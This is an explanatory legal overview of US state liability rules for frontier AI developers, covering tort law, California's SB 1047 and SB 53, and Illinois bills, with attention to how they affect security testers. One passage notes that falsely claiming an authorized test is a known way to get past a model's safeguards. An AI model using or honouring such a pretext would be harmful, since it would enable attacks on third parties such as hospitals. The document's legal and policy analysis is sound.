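# State liability laws for frontier AI developers and their treatment of security research

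## How liability works and what security research is

US state liability laws and bills for frontier AI developers define when the companies that build the most powerful AI models are legally responsible for serious harm. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and other states have proposed very different rules. Some would make developers pay the people their models injure, some let the state fine a developer that hides its safety practices, and some protect developers from lawsuits. The bills also count cyberattacks among the harms to prevent, so they matter to security professionals, who attack computer systems with permission to find and repair flaws.

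All of this supplements tort law, the older body of rules, made mostly by judges, that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully injured her and collect money. Tort law covers new technologies automatically. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they are its customers. Each state has its own tort law, which decides the case where no AI statute applies.

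Suppose an attacker with modest skills asks a commercial AI model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write code that exploits it. The code works, and the staff lose access to patient records for two days. They postpone a woman's operation, and she suffers permanent injury. The police never find the attacker. The woman may have a claim against the hospital for poor security, but she also wants to sue the company that built the model.

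### What the patient would have to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The patient would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury.

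The judge decides whether there was a duty. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow, provides that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to use reasonable care. That rule covers the patient's bodily injury. Her position would be weaker if the attacker had only published her medical file, because negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

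Courts sometimes decide that a whole class of defendants owes no duty, even for foreseeable physical harm. Car dealers, for instance, don't have to check that their customers have a valid license. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have also exempted gun manufacturers, partly because judges thought liability would be bad for society or hard for courts to manage. But Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's Supreme Court recognized a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse. A developer that lets a thief copy its model looks much like the holder of the anthrax. If the developer instead sells access to the public, it looks more like a car dealer, and the patient would have to persuade a judge that the comparison fails.

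A jury usually decides whether the developer breached its duty of care. It could consider whether the developer measured the model's hacking ability before release, trained it to refuse hacking requests, and watched for suspicious accounts. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that lawyers have had trouble building negligence cases against software makers because nobody can say with confidence what the standard of care is. Evidence that the developer fell short of the industry's own safety practices would help the patient, as would evidence that it broke a statute meant to prevent this sort of harm. Courts often treat such a violation as strong or even conclusive proof of negligence. Complying with the statute, however, does not normally end the case unless the legislature has said that it does. A safety statute can therefore affect a private lawsuit even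 if it gives nobody a new right to sue.

How a developer releases a model would also matter. Some developers keep a model on their own servers, where they can monitor use and suspend accounts. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a little technical skill can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. A jury might find publishing the weights careless, or might find it reasonable because of the benefits to independent safety researchers.

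Causation is probably the hardest part, because the patient has to prove two things. She must show that the attack would not have happened without the model, although the attacker might have succeeded with a rival model or ordinary hacking tools. She must also show that the model would not have helped the attacker if the developer had been careful. If she claims that the developer skipped a round of testing, she has to prove that the testing would have led it to add safeguards or withhold the model. Victims may not even learn that an attacker used AI.

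Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees this difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the proof of causation when they have strong evidence of negligence. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeals case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan argues that, similarly, a judge who has seen good evidence of carelessness may well let a jury decide a case about a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, even if the evidence of causation is unclear. But this prediction is based on other fields, so the patient could not count on it.

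The developer's other defense is that the attacker caused the harm. Lawyers call a later wrongdoer like this an intervening cause. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is that a third party's misuse cuts off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies publish their own warnings about cyberattacks, which makes it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen one. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and they sometimes call an injury unforeseeable simply because they think liability would be unfair.

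OpenAI is now contesting these points in a federal court in Florida, in suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Survivors and victims' families amended their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 25 that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too.

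The hospital patient could argue that her case is different, since working attack code is more than factual information. Her case might be closer to the suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, which alleges that ChatGPT drew up a personalized plan to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband.

### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm whether or not it was careful. The patient would not need to argue about testing and safeguards, but she would still have to prove causation. Strict liability traditionally applies to activities such as storing explosives in a populated area and keeping wild animals. Judges decide whether it applies by considering how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

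Frontier AI might be risky enough to count as abnormally dangerous. But courts are slow to add activities to the list, and they generally don't apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous thing once it has left the maker's hands. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous, and Ramakrishnan expects the most worrying AI capabilities to spread quickly. A legislature could override these limits by statute.

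Product liability is a separate set of rules for businesses that sell or distribute defective products. It is only partly strict, though people often call it strict liability. Under one common test for a defective design, courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to judging whether the maker was careless. Under another, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The patient might argue that a model without effective safeguards against hacking has a defective design.

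First, however, she would need a court to accept that the model is a product and not a service. The decisions so far point in different directions:

| Court and year | Subject | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| California Superior Court, 2023 | Social media platforms | Not products; negligence claims could proceed |
| Federal trial court, Northern California, 2023 | Design features of social media platforms | Some are products or product components |
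| Missouri Court of Appeals, 2025 | Lyft's ride-hailing app | Product |
| Federal trial court, Florida, 2025 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*) | AI chatbot | Product |

*Garcia* is the closest to the hospital case, but it was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Ramakrishnan concludes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software in general is a product. Even if courts decided that it is, there would be no sale or distribution if the attacker had stolen the model's weights, or if the model had escaped while the developer was using it internally. The patient would then have to rely on a negligence claim.

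### Damages, penalties and shields

If the patient wins, she collects damages, which are meant to compensate her and, in bad cases, also to punish the developer. A civil penalty is money that a company pays to the state for breaking a statute. The state can seek a penalty before anyone is harmed, for example when a developer fails to publish a document that the law requires. Because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, legislators worried about disasters that would bankrupt any developer have a reason to want rules that apply beforehand.

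Statutes also differ in who may enforce them. Some create a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the statute itself, while others leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, leaves enforcement to the attorney general, though Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* notes that people there can still bring ordinary negligence and product claims. Attorneys general can also use older laws. On October 14, 2026, eight of them each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) treats the suits as an application of consumer law.

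Some proposals would create a liability shield, which bars certain claims against a developer that meets stated conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls immunity in return for safety measures the "carrot", ordinary tort suits the "stick", and a scheme that compensates victims regardless of fault the "net". Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed this kind of shield for developers that opt in to certification by private bodies, protecting them from tort liability for their customers' misuse. Such a shield would apply to the hospital patient's claim.

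The effect of a liability shield depends on its conditions and thresholds. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 3444 as shielding developers from liability for death or serious injury to 100 or more people and for property damage above $1 billion, provided the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. One injured patient would keep her claim, but if 100 patients were seriously injured and the developer had published a plan, they would have to prove that it acted intentionally or recklessly.

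An affirmative defense protects a developer less than a liability shield does. The lawsuit goes ahead, and the developer escapes liability only if it raises the defense and proves the facts behind it, such as that it followed an approved safety standard. The difference is smaller when a legislature writes a shield whose conditions the developer has to prove. Legislatures can also remove defenses. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

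### Which developers the laws cover

The laws concern foundation models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text and other data and which can do many kinds of work. States commonly define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A data center that performs ten quintillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Many of the laws reserve the heaviest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds a set amount, usually $500 million a year. In Illinois, the two tests together are meant to cover a handful of companies. Legal Examiner lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among them.

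These thresholds are attractive because a company can count its computing operations and knows its revenue, whereas it may not know how dangerous a model is until well after training. They also spare universities and small firms the cost of compliance. But computing power is a rough measure of danger. Ramakrishnan notes that a little extra training, or the right software around a model, can considerably improve its performance on a task. If the hospital's attacker had used a model trained with a tenth of the threshold computing power, a law limited to frontier models would not apply, and the patient could rely only on tort law.

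### Security work with AI models

Security professionals routinely do much of what the attacker did. In penetration testing, an organization hires someone to break into its network as a criminal would and report how she got in. Vulnerability discovery means searching software for flaws, usually so that its maker can fix them. A red team is traditionally a group authorized to imitate an adversary's attack on an organization. AI companies have borrowed the term for attempts to make a model misbehave.

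These skills are dual-use, meaning that they can help defenders patch flaws and criminals exploit them. Anthropic said in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The hospital's own tester might type the same request as an attacker, and falsely claiming to be running an authorized test is a known way to get past a model's safeguards.

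Developers have responded partly by checking who the user is. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, launched in February 2026, lets people verify their identity to use models for riskier security work, and has an invitation-only tier for some researchers. Liability rules affect how much access such programs can offer. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer must pay whenever someone misuses the code its model writes, it has a strong incentive to refuse that code even to users who are probably harmless. Negligence creates some of the same pressure, because lawsuits are expensive even when the developer wins, but the developer can at least argue that the help it gave was justified.

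Security research involving AI comes in two kinds, which the law treats differently. One is testing the AI model itself, for instance by checking whether it can be tricked into planning an attack on a hospital. For this kind, the relevant permission is the AI company's. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work by outsiders, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They asked developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research (a legal safe harbor) and not to suspend the accounts of people doing it (a technical safe harbor). They adapted their definition of "good faith" from the Justice Department's 2022 definition, which covers accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a manner designed to avoid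 harm, with the results used primarily to promote safety or security.

The other kind is using a model to test somebody else's system, such as the hospital's network. The hospital, not the AI company, has to authorize the test. Without that authorization, a tester may be liable under computer-crime law even if her intentions are good. Even with it, she may still lose her account if the AI company's usage policy forbids the work. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed would not help her, because it covers research on the model itself.

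Frontier AI laws tend to encourage testing of the model itself, and Illinois requires independent audits of large developers. The laws treat the use of a model against other systems mainly as a cyberattack risk. Whether an authorized test counts as a cyberattack depends on how each bill defines the term, especially on whether the definition mentions the system owner's permission.

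## California's SB 1047 and its duty of care

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have imposed a duty of care on frontier AI developers. They would have had to take reasonable care to keep their models from causing or enabling a catastrophe, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. No court ever interpreted the text, so some of its most important phrases have no settled meaning.

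### Covered models

The bill applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. In April the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted Wiener's estimate that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

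A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, would have become a developer itself only if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing. A security firm that spent $50,000 training another company's model to recognize malware, for example, would have had no duties as a developer.

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. A model that cost $60 million to train would therefore have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted in June that the legislature might have to change the cost figure if dangerous models became cheap to train.

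### What developers had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by well-funded professional hackers, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control. The bill would also have required a written "safety and security protocol", an early version of what later laws call a safety framework, describing how the developer would test for catastrophic risks and when it would shut the model down. The public would have received a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have requested the full one.

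Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for its own business.

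In an ordinary negligence suit, the patient in the hospital example would have to argue about the standard of reasonable care. SB 1047 listed four factors for courts to consider when applying that standard: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer with an excellent protocol could still lose. But the bill established, at least for suits by the state, that a developer owed a duty of care.

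SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2026, and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. The bill would also have required companies that rented out very large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

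### Penalties and damages

Section 22606 put the attorney general in charge of enforcement. If a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a civil penalty. For a first violation, the penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later violation, up to 30 percent.

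| Cost of computing power | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

The cap depended on the model's cost, not the harm it caused. The developer of a $100 million model would have faced a maximum of $10 million whether the model contributed to a $2 billion disaster or damaged a single building.

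Damages had no such cap. The attorney general could recover monetary damages, punitive damages and legal fees, and could ask a court for an injunction against the developer. Earlier versions provided for damages to "persons aggrieved". The enrolled text, which went to the governor, listed only "monetary damages" and left unclear how a court would measure them or who would receive them. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability onto its users, and let courts hold affiliated companies liable if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid paying.

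The bill gave injured people no new right to sue, but it preserved their existing claims. The hospital patient could still have sued for negligence and cited a violation of the bill as evidence of carelessness. The state could also have acted on her injury, because the penalty provision required harm to only one person. It would have had to show that the developer broke one of its duties concerning catastrophic risk, perhaps by skipping a required test, and, despite the same difficulties with causation, that this caused her injury.

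A violation that neither hurt anyone nor created an imminent threat carried no penalty of this kind, though the attorney general could still seek a court order. Anthropic (2024) called this power "a vector for overreach" in its August 21 letter to Newsom.

### The cyberattack clause

The first critical harm on the bill's list was mass casualties caused by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the harm resulted from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack.

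"Conducting" covers an AI agent that breaks into a system itself. "Precise instructions" is harder to interpret, because the bill defined neither that phrase nor "cyberattack". Working code for breaking into a particular utility's control system would almost certainly count, and a general explanation of how ransomware spreads would not. Lawyers could argue either way about a model that discovers an unknown flaw and describes it without writing the attack. The final wording was narrower than the June version, which covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without specifying what the model had to contribute.

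The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. One small hospital might not have qualified, but a statewide hospital network probably would have. Attacks on other targets could fall under a separate clause, with the same damage threshold, for models that acted with limited human supervision and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. A final clause covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature in July to remove this clause as too vague, but it stayed in the bill.

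The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill's $500 million threshold was remarkably high and very hard to assess in early testing. It wanted the threshold removed for cyberattacks. A developer can measure whether its model writes working attack code, but a damage figure is much easier to apply after an attack than before a release, because the cost depends on who the target is, how good its backups are and how quickly anyone notices the attack.

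The high threshold did, however, help security professionals. The clause made no exception for attacks that a system's owner had authorized, but an authorized test that ends in a written report wouldn't cause $500 million in damage. The missing exception would have mattered more in a bill that covered smaller harms or didn't require any harm.

### Publicly accessible information

The bill excluded harm caused by information from a model if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information elsewhere. Without this exclusion, a developer might have been liable for harm caused by a model that repeated information from a textbook.

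An August amendment added the words "by an ordinary person". Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that information available only to people with highly specialized skills would no longer be excluded. His example was an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so his account shows what the bill's supporters intended.

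This distinction is awkward in computer security, where much attack knowledge is public but scattered. A security advisory with sample attack code on an open website would probably have been excluded, since anyone can download it. An attack that a model assembled from a dozen technical talks, source-code changes and forum posts probably wouldn't have been, even though a skilled tester could have found each piece. The text refers to whether an ordinary person can *access* the information, so one could argue that she needn't understand it, though Calvin's example suggests a stricter reading.

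The exclusion had two further limits. It covered only information, so it would not have helped a developer whose model itself carried out the attack. The information also had to be available from a source other than a covered model, so a developer could not have relied on the exclusion by showing that a rival's frontier model would have given the attacker the same code.

### What the bill meant for security researchers

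SB 1047 would have put no duties on people who only tested or used a model and affected them mainly through developers' choices.

SB 1047 was clearest about a developer's own red team. The duties that applied before release, and the ban on using a dangerous model, did not cover work exclusively related to training or "reasonable evaluation", so the team could have asked an unreleased model to plan an attack on a power grid to see whether it could. The developer still needed its cybersecurity protections and shutdown capability during the test, because those duties began before training.

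The text was less clear about outside testers. In July, Anthropic warned of a possible "catch-22" in which a developer could not give a model to external testers until someone had tested it. The enrolled text did not specifically mention external testing. It restricted making a model available for "commercial or public" use, but a confidential trial by a few invited experts is hard to describe as either, and a court would probably have treated it as reasonable evaluation.

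The bill would also have protected some of these testers as whistleblowers. Its definition of "employee" included contractors and unpaid advisors who assessed the risk of critical harm. If a contracted red-teamer believed that a developer was hiding a dangerous test result, she could have reported it to the attorney general, and the developer could not lawfully have retaliated.

The bill gave no comparable protection to independent researchers who tested a model after its release. It had no safe harbor like the one Longpre and colleagues had proposed, so a company could still have suspended a researcher's account. People who used a model to test other systems might have met more refusals, because a developer worried about reasonable care has a reason to block requests for attack code. Strict liability would have given developers a stronger reason to block those requests.

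Security practitioners were not prominent in the debate. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed AI safety groups, startups, investors and trade associations among the bill's supporters and opponents, but no professional body for penetration testers. The final bill did reserve one seat on the Board of Frontier Models for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

### Open-weight models and modified copies

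Critics argued that SB 1047 would make developers responsible for things they could not prevent, because a company cannot take a model back once it has published the weights.

Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, made this case early. Its executive Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener in June that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, argued that a company has little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Startups had their own reason to worry, because many build products on open-weight models they could not afford to train.

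SB 1047's shutdown requirement applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said so in its June analysis, adding that downloaded models would contain no permanent "kill switch". Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticized the requirement as if it were broader, warning in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that nobody would build a business on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

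The duty to prevent harm was broader than the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) suggested when it described the bill as making developers liable for models they "directly control". The bill used the words "controlled by the developer" in its provisions on shutdown and cybersecurity, but not in the duty to put safeguards in place or the ban on risky releases, both of which extended to a model's derivatives. Developers also had to account in their testing for changes that other people might make, including removing safeguards.

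The duty of care would have put open-weight developers at a disadvantage. They could not have relied on refusals, monitoring or account suspensions as safeguards, and would have had to argue that a model was acceptably safe without them.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of modified copies. At the time, the bill held the original developer responsible for a copy until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power that the threshold required for a new model. The committee cited OpenAI's report that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. That is about one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures the committee used for comparison.

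Wiener told a skeptical audience at the startup accelerator Y Combinator that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The August amendments excluded harm that the developer's release had neither caused nor "materially enabled". Calvin explained that the developer would not be liable if a criminal could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without the developer's weights.

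The same amendments also put the new $10 million floor for fine-tuning into the definition of a derivative, which seems to have created a gap. Under the literal text, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. A developer could have argued this in court but probably could not have relied on it, because the original model might still have "materially enabled" the harm and the developer still had to test for such changes.

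Even with the amendments, SB 1047 would have prevented the open release of a sufficiently dangerous model, as the bill's supporters wanted. Supporters and critics disagreed about whether such models were near and whether the protection was worth the loss of openness. Lofgren acknowledged that the risks might one day justify the precaution, but for now she cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models and not restrict them. Supporters of open release also argued that it improves security because more people examining a model will find more of its flaws.

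Lofgren and a colleague, Anna Eshoo, also objected that a California law could not stop somebody from publishing a model in another state, after which Californians could download it (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). This objection is fair for anonymous or foreign publishers but weaker for a large American company, since the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based.

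### How the bill changed

The version the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April 2024 was much harsher. It would have required a developer to decide before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, and to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that could rule them out would have been exempt from most of the other duties. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates and issued safety standards. A court could have ordered a developer to delete a model.

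An industry coalition complained that the bill made training impossible, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, because a developer that could not certify its model as safe could still train it with additional safeguards.

In June the Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the exemption for models that a developer had declared safe. Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, which made the bill stricter. The larger changes came on August 15 in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and most of them favored developers.

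| Subject | Before August 15 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Certification | Under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no new crime |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a larger board |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
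| Fine-tuning | Computing threshold only | Computing threshold and $10 million |
| Prices for AI models and computing | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | No requirement |

Anthropic had asked for most of this in its July letter. The company argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods, and that the bill should concentrate on making companies pay for actual catastrophes. It wanted the bill to drop the new agency and the references to perjury, greatly narrow penalties where no harm had occurred, and make the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging reasonable care. According to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’*, Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" from the company, though not all of them.

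Others had also pressed for changes. In an August 8 letter, the Firefox maker Mozilla (2024), the AI research group EleutherAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face criticized the old standard of reasonable assurance as open-ended. The bill had explained only that the term did not mean full or practical certainty. Calvin attributed the end of the price rules to startups and larger companies, and the removal of the Frontier Model Division to people worried about bureaucracy.

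The change from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care shifted the requirement from the result to the developer's conduct. Under the earlier standard, a developer had to give grounds for believing that its model would be safe. A careful developer can meet the new standard even if its model later does harm in a way nobody could have foreseen. Courts also have long experience with reasonable care. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

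Anthropic did not get every change it wanted. The bill kept its rules for cloud companies and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Even so, Anthropic told Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety practices, because nothing then prevented them from making misleading statements about their protocols.

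### The arguments over liability and speculative harm

Many opponents thought the bill punished the wrong party. NetChoice, a technology trade group, joined others in asking Newsom to veto it. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Mozilla and its co-signers compared a developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

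Anthropic rejected a similar comparison between AI developers and laptop manufacturers. It wrote that courts rightly don't blame the manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that the developer should investigate catastrophic uses of the model and take reasonable measures against them.

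Anthropic's argument is the stronger one here, at least for models that a developer runs itself. The idea was also familiar from ordinary negligence law. But in security work, refusals can block legitimate work along with harmful requests, and a developer that acted sensibly might still fear that a jury, after a disaster, would think it should have refused. The NetChoice letter also quoted eight members of Congress who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control users completely, though the enrolled text did not require this.

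Opponents also objected that the disasters in the bill were imaginary. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill forced developers to engage in "speculative fiction". In a more measured letter, Lofgren said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and that the state should attend to misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, which were already hurting people. On the evidence, she cited work on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. Kapoor also helped propose the safe harbor for AI testing.

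Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, supported SB 1047. He told the committee that the risks were "very real" and that the bill took a sensible approach. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, called it practical and a major step toward what he had recommended to legislators. Wiener told KQED that the risks were "not science fiction at all." He argued that people already try to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier.

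In 2024 neither side could prove its case. Anthropic predicted that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years, and its forecast looks sound for cybersecurity, given the software flaws the company reported in April 2026. This makes the cyberattack clause harder to dismiss as fiction, though it doesn't show that a $500 million attack would have followed or that SB 1047 would have prevented one. Lofgren had a stronger argument when she pointed out that developers lacked standard tests for catastrophic risk. She wrote that the bill required them to adhere to federal guidance that did not yet exist, but the enrolled text required them only to consider it.

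OpenAI's objection was mainly about who should regulate. In its August 21 letter, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and supported federal regulation. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, preferred federal policy to a patchwork of state laws and warned that companies might leave California, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Lofgren and Eshoo also preferred federal action, although they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against preemption. Anthropic agreed that national security was in theory a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

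### The votes and the veto

SB 1047 passed easily at every stage. The Senate approved it 32 to 1 on May 21, and two Assembly committees then approved it 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The full Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15 on August 28, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it.

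In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He also thought the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

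The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had made a similar point in April, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that the definition was both too broad and too narrow. Wiener had answered that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. Nobody could rule out dangerous capabilities in a model larger than any yet built, he argued, so the threshold identified the models that needed testing.

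Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger, and the fixed $100 million threshold would have permanently excluded dangerous models that were cheap to train. But that is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left even the large ones uncovered. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, attacked this part of Newsom's veto message on his blog, thezvi.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment or used for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. This reasoning suits a system that screens loan applications or controls a hospital ventilator, but it doesn't work well for misuse. The attacker in the hospital example used an ordinary commercial model that no hospital had deployed, so a rule limited to high-risk deployments would not have applied.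 The duties in SB 1047 also covered the model as a whole, so a developer did not have to separately assess every recipe or email the model might write.

His last reason was that regulation should follow evidence about where AI capabilities are heading. The bill partly provided for this by requiring the Government Operations Agency to revise the computing thresholds each year in light of the scientific literature. But the agency could not have revised the dollar thresholds, and its first deadline was more than two years away.

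Newsom's message did not mention open-weight models or whether developers should be liable for other people's misuse. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which dropped the duty of care and relied on disclosure.

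## California's SB 53 and civil penalties for failing to disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they publish, report certain incidents to the state, and avoid misleading anyone about the risks. The state can seek a civil penalty against developers that fail to do so. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, the act does not require developers to take reasonable care.

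### What developers must publish and report

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the act's full text. The act uses the common threshold of 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning, and places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as how it decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it handles the risks of using models inside the company. The act doesn't prescribe these approaches, but it requires the developer to comply with its own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and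 a justification within 30 days.

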